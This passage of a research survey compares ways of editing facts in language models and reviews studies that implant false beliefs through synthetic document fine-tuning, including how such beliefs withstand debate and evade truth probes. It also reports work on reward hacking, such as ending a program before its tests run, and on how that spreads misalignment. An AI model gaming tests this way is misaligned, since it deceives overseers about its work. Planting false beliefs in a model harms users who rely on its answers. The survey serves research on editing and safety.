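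A new method's measured gain also depends on how well the researchers ran the older methods they compared it with. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) describes a problem in EasyEdit, a software library that many editing papers use. With one setting, the library restores the original weights as soon as an edit finishes, so any text generated afterwards comes from the unedited model. Yan and colleagues and the SAKE researchers both used EasyEdit, but ROME's near-perfect scores on their edit prompts make this error unlikely in those tests. Poorly chosen settings for the older methods are harder to detect. Ye and colleagues beat a method designed to reduce overfitting mainly by lowering MEMIT's learning rate, and a similar adjustment might close part of the gap between MEMIT and CoRE.

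CoRE and REP could work together, because CoRE changes how the editor computes the new value and REP changes which keys reach it, but neither paper tests the combination. None of the tests in the table checks whether the model would still accept a reliable document showing that the edited fact is out of date. SAKE's late intervention seems especially likely to stop the model from accepting such a document.

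## Are in-context and retrieval-based edits more robust than weight edits?

Edits supplied in the prompt usually survive rewording and added text better than weight edits, but most of them fail when a user objects. They also lose much of their advantage when the system has to find the right edit itself. In one test, Llama-2-7B-chat with in-context editing answered 85% of multi-step questions correctly when the researchers supplied the relevant edit, but only 21% when the system had to search for it among all the stored edits.

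### Where each kind of edit can fail

A weight edit fails if the prompt doesn't activate it. For example, the name "Timothy D. Cook" might produce a key too far from the one for "Tim Cook", so the model still gives its original answer, "Apple".

A retrieval-based editor keeps the note "Tim Cook works for Amazon" outside the model and adds it to the prompt when it seems relevant. This can go wrong in three ways:

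- The search misses the note. A question about "the man who succeeded Steve Jobs" shares almost no words with it, so the model answers from memory.
- The search returns the note for the wrong question. Asked where Tim Cook studied, the model reads about Amazon and may give that as the answer.
- The model reads the note but still answers "Apple", because its stored answer is stronger.

Many tests of in-context editing supply the right fact with every question, so they measure only how often the model overrides that fact, not how often retrieval fails to find it.

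### When the model overrules the supplied fact

In *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Wang and Xu (2025) put statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" before a question about the same fact. They tested Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B only on facts the models could already recall. The new answer became more probable than the old one in just 14–19% of cases, depending on the wording.

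Their explanation is that the model has already recalled "Paris" by the time it reads "is", so "Berlin" conflicts with a vector inside the model. When they replaced the late-layer vectors at "is" with a vector representing the new answer, success rose to 66–69%. This fits the explanation, but inserting a "Berlin" vector could make "Berlin" more likely even without a conflict. One of the reported averages can't be right as defined. With the question-and-answer wording, the new answer led by 23 percentage points on average, but it was ahead in only 19% of cases. Even if it had led by 100 points in all of those cases, the average could not exceed 19 points.

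Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, call facts that resist in-context edits "stubborn knowledge". They compared the model's raw scores with and without the new fact in the prompt. These are two of their failures on Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Supplied fact | Old answer's score | New answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| The official language of France is English | French: 19.3 → 17.6 | English: 12.2 → 17.1 |
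| London is in Australia | Europe: 27.4 → 22.7 | Australia: 13.7 → 18.1 |

Supplying the fact greatly raised the new answer's score in both examples, but the old answer was still about 1.7 times as probable as the new one in the French example and about 100 times as probable in the London example. Bi and colleagues describe the remaining gap as extremely small, which is true only of the French example.

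Their remedy, DeCK, runs the model with and without the new fact and favours words that the fact made more likely:

score = log P(word, with the new fact) − γ × log P(word, without it)

With γ at 0.2, "French" scores 17.58 − 0.2 × 19.27 = 13.73 and "English" scores 17.06 − 0.2 × 12.21 = 14.62, so the new answer, "English", scores higher. Raw scores can replace log probabilities here because the two differ only by a constant within each run. The same calculation leaves "Europe" ahead of "Australia" by 1.9, though this example omits the boost DeCK also gives to words from the edit.

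DeCK raised the accuracy of in-context editing on multi-step questions from 31.6% to 54.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It takes about 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation. Its accuracy is sensitive to the parameter γ, falling on Llama-2-13B-chat from 84.6% at γ = 0.2 to 48.5% at γ = 0.5. DeCK also makes the model more likely to follow a supplied fact that is false.

### Finding the right note

The 85% and 21% at the start of this section come from Bi and colleagues. The drop is so large partly because a multi-step question often doesn't name the edited subject. For example, a question about the home city of the iPhone maker's chief executive doesn't mention Tim Cook. MeLLo, which splits a question into smaller ones and searches the same store of edits for each, reached 33%.

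In *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented EREN, an early attempt to stop the model from using the wrong note. EREN retrieves the five notes most similar to a question and asks the model to answer from them or reply "unanswerable". If the model replies "unanswerable", it answers again without the notes.

Besides the usual locality questions, the EREN researchers asked about other facts concerning the same subject, which are harder for an editor that relies on matching names. These are the results on CounterFact after 1,024 edits:

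| Method | Edit succeeds (%) | Answer unchanged, similar subject (%) | Answer unchanged, same subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 96.9 | 89.3 | 33.1 |
| SERAC, trained on more similar questions | 93.9 | 89.4 | 63.4 |
| Notes in the prompt, no relevance check | 98.4 | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| EREN | 96.9 | 97.0 | 95.9 |

The relevance check accounted for most of the difference. Without it, the model gave the new answer just as reliably but changed most of its other answers. The check depends on the model's ability to follow instructions. EREN used FLAN-T5, which is trained to follow instructions, and its combined score fell by about half on a version of T5 without that training.

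The comparison is somewhat unfair to SERAC, which was trained on zsRE but not on CounterFact. The researchers also used other models to filter out mislabelled questions, which may have made the remaining set easier. Some filtering was necessary because 37% of the unrelated questions they checked by hand in the original data were mislabelled.

EREN also correctly answered every "Is it true that…?" question about an edit, while SERAC got them all wrong. However, the correct answer was always "yes", and the relevant note contained almost the same sentence as the question.

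Newer systems still retrieve the wrong notes. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) reports that adding a retrieved note raised overall accuracy on CounterFact from 41% to 79% with Llama-3.1-8B. But on zsRE, questions about the same subject as an edit could retrieve that edit even when it was irrelevant, and locality was only 76%. Two small trained adapters, with a router to choose between them, raised locality to 88%. These scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so they don't measure what the model would write.

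Rewording a question can also make a memory search fail. *ManiEdit* (2026) introduces an editor designed to make the model absorb whole passages, and compares it with methods that look edits up in a memory. On reworded questions, the editor scored an average of about 11 points higher than the best memory-based method on one measure of overlap with the correct answers. The paper takes this as proof that the model has internalised the facts, but the memory-based methods may just have failed more often to find the right entry when questions were reworded. *EngramEdit* (2026) tries to prevent such failures by updating the memory entries for several wordings of a fact together. It reports that edited facts stay accessible through different wordings over 5,000 successive edits.

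### How a supplied fact can derail the reasoning

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* that in-context editing often fails to preserve a model's ability to reason, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 300 multi-step questions and compared the steps it took before and after editing. To answer where Tim Cook's employer has its headquarters, for example, the model should first find the employer and then its headquarters, even if an edit changes who employs him.

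They scored how similar the two lists of steps were:

similarity = (sum of the similarities between steps in the same position) / (number of steps in the longer list)

The ideal score is 1, but the three in-context methods scored at most 0.65, and MEMIT scored lower than all three. When given a new fact, the model sometimes tried to resolve the conflict with its stored knowledge, or stopped reasoning.

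For two of the in-context methods, the "before" test retrieved the original fact the same way the "after" test retrieved the edited one. Extra text in the prompt therefore can't explain the change, and the likely cause is a conflict with the model's memory. The score may exaggerate the damage, though. If the model adds a step to check the employer before moving on to the headquarters, every later step shifts by one position, and the score could fall to about a third even though the model completed both original steps. Comparing two runs of the unedited model would show how much the steps vary without an edit.

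Their method, DecKER, separates planning from looking up facts. For the Tim Cook question, it would work like this:

1. The model writes a plan with blanks: "Tim Cook works for (company). That company has its headquarters in (city)."
2. The system searches the stored edits for the first statement. It accepts the best match if its similarity score is above 1.5 and beats the next match by more than 0.1. If only one condition holds, the model decides.
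3. The system writes "Amazon" in the first blank and wherever the plan refers to the same company.
4. No edit matches the second statement, so the model fills in "Seattle" from memory.

The simplest version of DecKER, an in-context method, answered 57.8% of the questions in a version of MQuAKE with 2,764 edits. Earlier in-context methods scored between 8.9% and 36.0%, and the weight editors AlphaEdit and MEMIT scored 7.0% and 6.8%. RAE, which searches a graph of facts, scored 54.3%. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the retrieval method MeLLo scored only 1.7%, below AlphaEdit's 7.1%, so retrieval does not always beat weight editing.

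These scores are little evidence of robustness to rewording, because a question counted as correct if the model answered any one of its three versions correctly. DecKER also writes the answer from an accepted edit directly into the plan, so the model has no chance to overrule it. That helps when the edit is right, but the same step would insert an outdated or wrongly matched fact.

### Why the scores for in-context editing disagree

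Published success rates for in-context editing on simple prompts range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers set up the method.

The lowest score comes from Park and colleagues, who tested IKE with 1,000 edits on Llama-3-8B. Under their strict 50-token rule, IKE succeeded 0.4% of the time, less often than the unedited model. It scored 68.8% when they compared only the probabilities of the two answers, so the supplied facts had some effect.

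Park and colleagues don't explain how they put 1,000 edits in the prompt. Together, the edits would take up roughly 10,000 tokens, more than the 8,192 that Llama-3-8B accepts. If they retrieved a few edits for each question, the search may have failed. Either way, 0.4% is a poor estimate of how often a model follows one relevant fact. Ma and colleagues tested IKE one edit at a time, and 99.7% of the outputs contained the new answer.

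The prompt's instructions matter too. Wang and Xu's 14–19% came from prompts that stated a falsehood without telling the model to accept it. Huang and colleagues also left out IKE's worked examples. In-context editing still ranked second to GRACE on the original questions in HalluEditBench, though it did poorly under repeated objections. In the *SAKE* tests, the prompt began with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact, but no more than 4% of the edits held up when a user expressed doubt.

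In-context edits are especially vulnerable to objections because the new fact is only another sentence in the prompt. If an earlier line says that Cook works for Amazon and the user then insists on Apple, the user's claim matches what the model learned in training. A deployed system could repeat the edited fact after the objection, perhaps with a source, and a fair test of in-context editing would allow that.

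### Comparing the families directly

No study tests every family on every problem. In this table, scores can be compared within a row because they come from the same study, but not between rows. All scores are percentages, and higher is better:

| Test, model and source | Weight editor | Fact supplied in the prompt | External memory or retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt alone, Llama-2-7B (Ma and colleagues) | MEMIT: 99.9 | IKE: 99.7 | SERAC: 100.0 |
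| Fill in the blank, same model and source | MEMIT: 73.4 | IKE: 97.8 | SERAC: 1.4 |
| After a passage about the subject, same model and source | MEMIT: 81.2 | IKE: 93.2 | SERAC: 70.9 |
| User's doubt, same model and source | MEMIT: 24.2 | IKE: 1.3 | SERAC: 9.0 |
| Other answers about the subject unchanged, Llama-3-8B (Huang and colleagues) | ROME, MEMIT: below 40 | New fact only: about 60 | GRACE: below 40 |
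| Multi-step questions, relevant edit supplied, Llama-3-8B (Bi and colleagues) | ROME: 14.5 | IKE: 31.6 | Not tested |
| Multi-step questions, search among all edits, Llama-3.1-8B (Wang and colleagues) | AlphaEdit: 7.0 | Not tested | DecKER: 57.8 |
| Strict 50-token rule, 1,000 edits, Llama-3-8B (Park and colleagues) | MEMIT: 90.9 | IKE: 0.4 (set-up unclear) | Not tested |

In-context editing does best in the second and third rows, but the researchers gave it the relevant fact each time, while SERAC had to decide whether its stored edit applied. An in-context editor that had to find the relevant fact itself could fail the way SERAC did on fill-in-the-blank questions.

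None of these comparisons includes a document in the prompt that contradicts the supplied fact. Such documents made AlphaEdit's weight edits less reliable, but a model with two conflicting texts in its prompt might at least compare their dates and sources.

### Do newer models follow supplied facts better?

Bi and colleagues suggest that stronger models are harder to edit in context because they are more confident in what they know. When the researchers supplied the relevant edit, IKE's accuracy on multi-step questions was 85.4% with Llama-2-7B, 63.8% with Llama-2-13B and 31.6% with Llama-3-8B. But a model can also miss these questions because it reasons poorly or because the prompt doesn't suit it.

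They also collected the facts on which IKE had failed more than two-thirds of the time. On the set for Llama-2-13B, ROME scored 40.2% and IKE 29.4%. Selecting facts by IKE's failures puts IKE at a disadvantage, so this result doesn't show that weight editing is generally better for facts that are hard to edit.

Later results don't show a steady decline. In He and colleagues' experiment on a 2025 reasoning model, IKE succeeded on 87% of false facts about popular entities. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DecKER's score rose from 42.1% on Qwen2.5-7B to 50.8% on the 14-billion-parameter version, while the score of PokeMQA, another retrieval method, fell from 7.1% to 2.3%. With GPT-4o-mini, PokeMQA reached 51.3% on a sample of 300 questions. The method and prompt seem to matter at least as much as the model's size or age. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026.

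## Do edits change anything like a belief?

Weight edits such as AlphaEdit's rarely produce anything like a belief, but training a model on thousands of documents that treat the new fact as true often does, at least by current tests. The main evidence comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. After document training, the model used most of these facts in tasks that never asked about them and defended them in debate. The facts held up less well when they clashed with basic science or history, and a later experiment suggests that an implanted belief may not guide what the model learns next.

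### What would count as a belief

Calling something a belief here doesn't require the model to be conscious. The word can describe the work that a piece of stored information does. If a model believed in this sense that Tim Cook works for Amazon, it would meet four conditions:

- **Use:** It would rely on the fact in tasks that don't ask for it, such as addressing a letter to Cook at work.
- **Robustness:** It would keep the fact when a user objected without evidence, or when it reasoned at length.
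- **Fit:** Its related answers would change too, so it would no longer describe Cook as running the company that makes the iPhone.
- **Representation:** Its internal vectors for the statement would resemble those for other statements it accepts.

Completing "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Amazon" shows none of these, because a link between the name and the word is enough to produce that answer. Edited models often write the new answer but choose the old one when given a list of options, and researchers can usually still recover the old answer from the edited weights.

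All four conditions are matters of degree, and unedited models fail them too. Edited facts should therefore be compared with facts that the same model learned in its original training. Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one of those facts. They count how well it fits with related facts as part of how the model uses it.

### What should an edited model believe?

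Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that researchers often can't say what a successful edit would look like. They list twelve open problems. Five concern what a good revision would be, and most of these would trouble a human reasoner as well:

- **Many possible worlds:** If Obama and Trudeau turn out to be compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. Nobody can write down the right answer to "Obama's nationality is".
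- **Background beliefs:** The same evidence can rationally lead two people to different conclusions. A strange answer after an edit might come from something else the model believed all along.
- **Unlimited editing:** Developers may want to be able to change any belief, but some changes have consequences that nobody can trace. If the moon were made of cheese, what did the Apollo missions bring back?
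- **Missing context:** An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" arrives with no source or evidence. A model should perhaps accept it from a developer and doubt it from a stranger.
- **Cost:** Working out every consequence takes computing power that an agent may need for other things. Hase and colleagues knew of no study that compared editors at equal computing cost.

Benchmarks have three more problems. First, experts may not agree on the correct answer. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but they may disagree about how much. Second, some test questions are vague, such as one in CounterFact that asks for Tom Hanks's profession and accepts only "actor". Third, most benchmarks at the time replaced true answers with false ones, so they did little to test whether editing can correct errors. HalluEditBench and QAEdit have since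 dealt with this last problem by editing only facts that the model gets wrong.

The remaining four concern whether language models have editable beliefs. A model trained on text by millions of people may have learned to imitate many kinds of writer, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. That could explain why some edits disappear when the surrounding text changes. A model might also be more like a database, which stores entries whether or not they agree. Even if it does have beliefs, it was trained to predict fixed text, not to revise what it knows, so a few training steps that make "Amazon" more probable may not change what it believes. A model can also express confidence in two ways, by giving "Amazon" a probability of 80% or by writing "Amazon, I'm 80% sure", and an edit can change one without changing the other.

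### A comparison with an ideal reasoner

To get clear right answers, Hase and colleagues generated an artificial corpus of 204 million tokens, containing about 100,000 facts about people, places and other entities from Wikidata. Some facts depended on others; for example, where someone studied made certain occupations more likely. They trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on this corpus, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

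They then fitted an ideal Bayesian reasoner to the same sentences. It counts how often each answer appears:

P(answer) = (1 + sentences giving that answer) / (number of possible answers + all sentences on the question)

An edit counts as 1,000 extra sentences, or in some tests as just enough to bring the new answer to 95%. For a fact that depends on another, the reasoner averages over the possibilities:

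P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school), summed over all schools

Suppose Tim Cook has four possible employers, and a corpus contains ten sentences with Apple as his employer and none with the other three. Adding one to each employer's count gives Apple a probability of 11/14, or 79%, and Amazon 1/14, or 7%. An edit equivalent to 1,000 sentences with Amazon as his employer raises Amazon's probability to 1,001/1,014, or 99%. If 80% of Amazon's staff live in Seattle, 5% of Apple's staff do, and no one at the other two companies does, the probability that Cook lives in Seattle should rise from 10% to 79%.

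Hase and colleagues edited their model with a very small LoRA update to the kind of matrix that ROME changes. These are the results for edits that should also have changed a related fact:

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact: agrees with the ideal reasoner | 90% | 100% |
| Related fact, same subject: agrees | 97% | 1% |
| Related fact: average error in probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |
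| Same relation, different subject: agrees | 91% | 90% |

One edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates studied. In this world, her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't infer this. It also failed to accept the statement about her new university when the words "is true" were added to the end.

The 1% figure probably overstates how badly edits spread in larger models. The small model handled "true", "and" and "not" poorly even before the edits. It may also have memorised each person's occupation without learning that occupations depend on schools. If so, editing the school could hardly have changed the occupation. Asking the model for the occupation of a new person whose school it knew would test this. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-J did carry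 over to some multi-step questions.

### Three ways to implant a fact

*Believe It or Not* uses a full-sized model and facts that differ in how plausible they are:

| Kind of false fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
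| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

For each one, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact holds, with supporting details and consequences. This partly avoids the problem of many possible worlds, because the description specifies which one the model should adopt. They then implanted the fact in three ways:

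- **Prompting:** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
- **Weight editing:** They broke the description into single-sentence claims, each with a subject, an old answer and a new answer, and installed them with AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning:** A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that take the fact for granted. The researchers trained Llama on these with LoRA, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

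The documents averaged about 500 tokens, for a total of 20 million tokens and a cost of roughly $80 per fact. Each began with a special tag that was included in the model's input, but the model was not trained to produce it. When the tag and the web pages were left out of training, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

### Which facts behaved like beliefs?

One of the egregious facts is that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model used this fact, the researchers asked it for smart oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in text that asserted the fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over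 several turns.

The test of internal representation used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to separate a model's vectors for true statements from those for false ones. The ordinary probe was trained on 200 statements about unrelated subjects. A stricter probe was also trained on other implanted facts, some true and some false, so it could learn what distinguishes an implanted falsehood.

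The percentages for each method appear only in bar charts, so this table gives the pattern that Slocum and colleagues describe:

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in other tasks | Usually, but less for egregious facts | Poor | Usually, but less for egregious facts |
| Keeps it under scrutiny and debate | Often gives it up | Poor | Usually, but less for egregious facts |
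| Ordinary probe | Reads it as true, except the most egregious facts | Poor | Reads it as true, except the most egregious facts |
| Stricter probe | Detects the falsehood | Detects the falsehood | Misses all the after-cutoff facts and 3 of 5 before-cutoff facts, detects the rest |

The Kansas example shows the difference in robustness. Voters actually rejected the amendment, but the document-trained model answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%, even after being told that its training had included something false. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both gave the true result.

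A fact's plausibility to the unedited model was a good predictor of the edit's success. The probability the model assigned to the false answer in a two-option question accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted much less.

The results for events after the cutoff need some caution. The unedited model already favoured many of the false versions, because the real events were surprising. On open-ended questions about these events, it declined to answer half the time, compared with 20% for the document-trained model, and the scores exclude these refusals. The events before the cutoff are a better test because the training had to override facts the model had already learned.

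Results were less consistent for egregiously false facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six of the facts and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions. It changed its position during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one trace, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question claims they firmly hold, so later models could behave differently.

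Belief in the implanted fact fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth. The unedited model shifted about as far toward the falsehood when the search supported it. It is reasonable for a model to defer to a detailed, authoritative source, so this drop counts less against the implanted fact than a drop after a bare objection would. Still, an agent with web access could soon stop believing the implanted fact.

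### Why consistency matters more than realism

Slocum and colleagues also tested which qualities make the documents effective. They started with a poor set that contradicted the intended description in places, stated the fact vaguely and contained obvious flaws such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised the set several times, targeting a different weakness each time. Making the documents consistent with the description or having them state the fact more directly improved belief substantially, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

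Apparent authority made little difference either. Results were similar whether the documents attributed the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests. Even when every document opened with a notice saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, belief fell only for the egregious facts. When asked, the unedited Llama identified many of the documents as artificial, yet it still learned from them. *Negation Neglect* (2026) also describes models learning a claim as true even though the training text marks it as false.

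The way training works probably explains this. Thousands of consistent documents all push the weights toward 450°F, while contradictory ones partly cancel out. A warning at the top of a document is more text to predict from, and training doesn't require the model to discount what follows.

One kind of warning that did work was an instruction to pretend the false fact was true. A model trained on conversations that began with this instruction no longer asserted the fact once the instruction was removed. It had apparently learned to role-play without changing its ordinary answers.

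Document training can leave a model with something that works like a belief, though not through anything like rational revision. Hase and colleagues want a model to weigh the source of a claim, and a careful reader would discount 40,000 articles labeled as fake.

The variety of the training documents also matters. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on more varied documents, but considerably worse on indirect ones. Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

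### Is the comparison with weight editing fair?

AlphaEdit received a list of short claims, while document training received 20 million tokens, and this difference must explain part of the gap. Slocum and colleagues also gave AlphaEdit many rewordings of each claim and saw no consistent gain, but it still had far less data and computing than document training. The paraphrase experiment is better controlled because both sets had the same number of documents. It shows that volume alone doesn't produce a deep belief, but it compares two kinds of fine-tuning and doesn't test AlphaEdit.

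The facts also suited AlphaEdit less well than the other method. AlphaEdit links a short subject to a short answer, but "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and adding the missing words changes the vector that AlphaEdit uses as its key. A fairer comparison would use both methods to teach the same simple fact, such as Tim Cook's employer, and then apply the same tests of use and debate.

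It is also unclear whether a model should accept the egregious facts. An inverse cube law conflicts with everything else the model has learned about orbits, so resistance could be a sign that its knowledge is coherent. Hase and colleagues cite the philosophers Quine and Ullian, who describe beliefs as a web in which the central ones are hardest to overturn. On this view, a low score for the gravity fact is a limit of the technique but isn't evidence that models lack beliefs. Still, a comment on *Negation Neglect* points out that models firmly accept many true events that would have sounded implausible beforehand. If ordinary training can establish those, implausibility can't be the only obstacle for document training.

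### What the probes can and can't detect

The ordinary probe gave similar readings for prompted models and models trained on documents, even though the prompted models often abandoned the fact when challenged. A reading of "true" is therefore weak evidence that a model believes the fact. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

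The stricter probe can err the other way. Slocum and colleagues found that it had learned features for false claims, but also for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal something is. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have responded to that. Training it on implanted true facts was meant to prevent this shortcut. Without those facts, the probe detected more of the before-cutoff falsehoods. The researchers also ran the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, with 40 facts implanted at once, so its results don't describe the 70B model that defended its implanted facts in debate.

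*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether document training has worked requires the same methods as checking whether any model believes anything, and that a model with an implanted fact might still be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence against role-play by putting models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model told to pretend often dropped the false fact, while document-trained models more often kept false facts that were subtle or set before the training cutoff.

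### Does an implanted belief affect later learning?

If existing beliefs affect what a reasoner concludes from new evidence, an implanted belief should affect what a model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this with reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that such tricks are acceptable can keep the bad behavior from spreading.

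Jose and Stastny tried to teach the same idea beforehand by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then passed tests adapted from *Believe It or Not*, including debate. But when it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Adding the instruction during training did work.

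In a second experiment, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, and models that later learned to hack did adopt those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. Changing Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon also overrides an old association, but "reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgment and may behave differently from a fact about an employer. A factual version of the test would implant Cook's move to Amazon, train the model on news that Amazon had relocated all its staff to Denver, and then ask where Cook works.

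Other follow-ups disagree about how far implanted beliefs spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that fine-tuning a model on documents about subjects such as factory farming changed its answers to closely related questions but not its behaviour on other tasks. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to test whether related beliefs also changed, such as whether a model that learns of a new planet expects astronomy textbooks to be revised. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the change spread to related beliefs but also disturbed unrelated ones. It spread less reliably in an 8-billion-parameter model, where unrelated beliefs stayed stable.

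### Believing whatever the prompt supplies

Researchers mostly use document training to study AI safety, for example to see how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Each new belief needs its own training run. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any fact placed inside a special tag. Each training document came after a tag stating the fact the document took for granted.

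A response counted as belief only if it followed the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. For simple questions about facts absent from training, the share of responses that met this test rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model still gave in to a user's objections more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

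Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following the fact without citing the prompt raised the rate further on some tests. Sutradhar and Roger point out that it also made the measure less trustworthy, because the model might have learned only to stop mentioning the tag. So they looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's intermediate vectors. These words were prominent when the original model read a false fact in the tag, but not when the trained model did.

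Training models on documents about one false fact made them worse at telling real things from invented ones, a side effect that standard tests of ability would miss. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional and scored how well they distinguished the two, with 1 as a perfect score. The original model scored 0.938, and the models trained on one false fact averaged 0.620. The model trained with tags kept most of the original ability.
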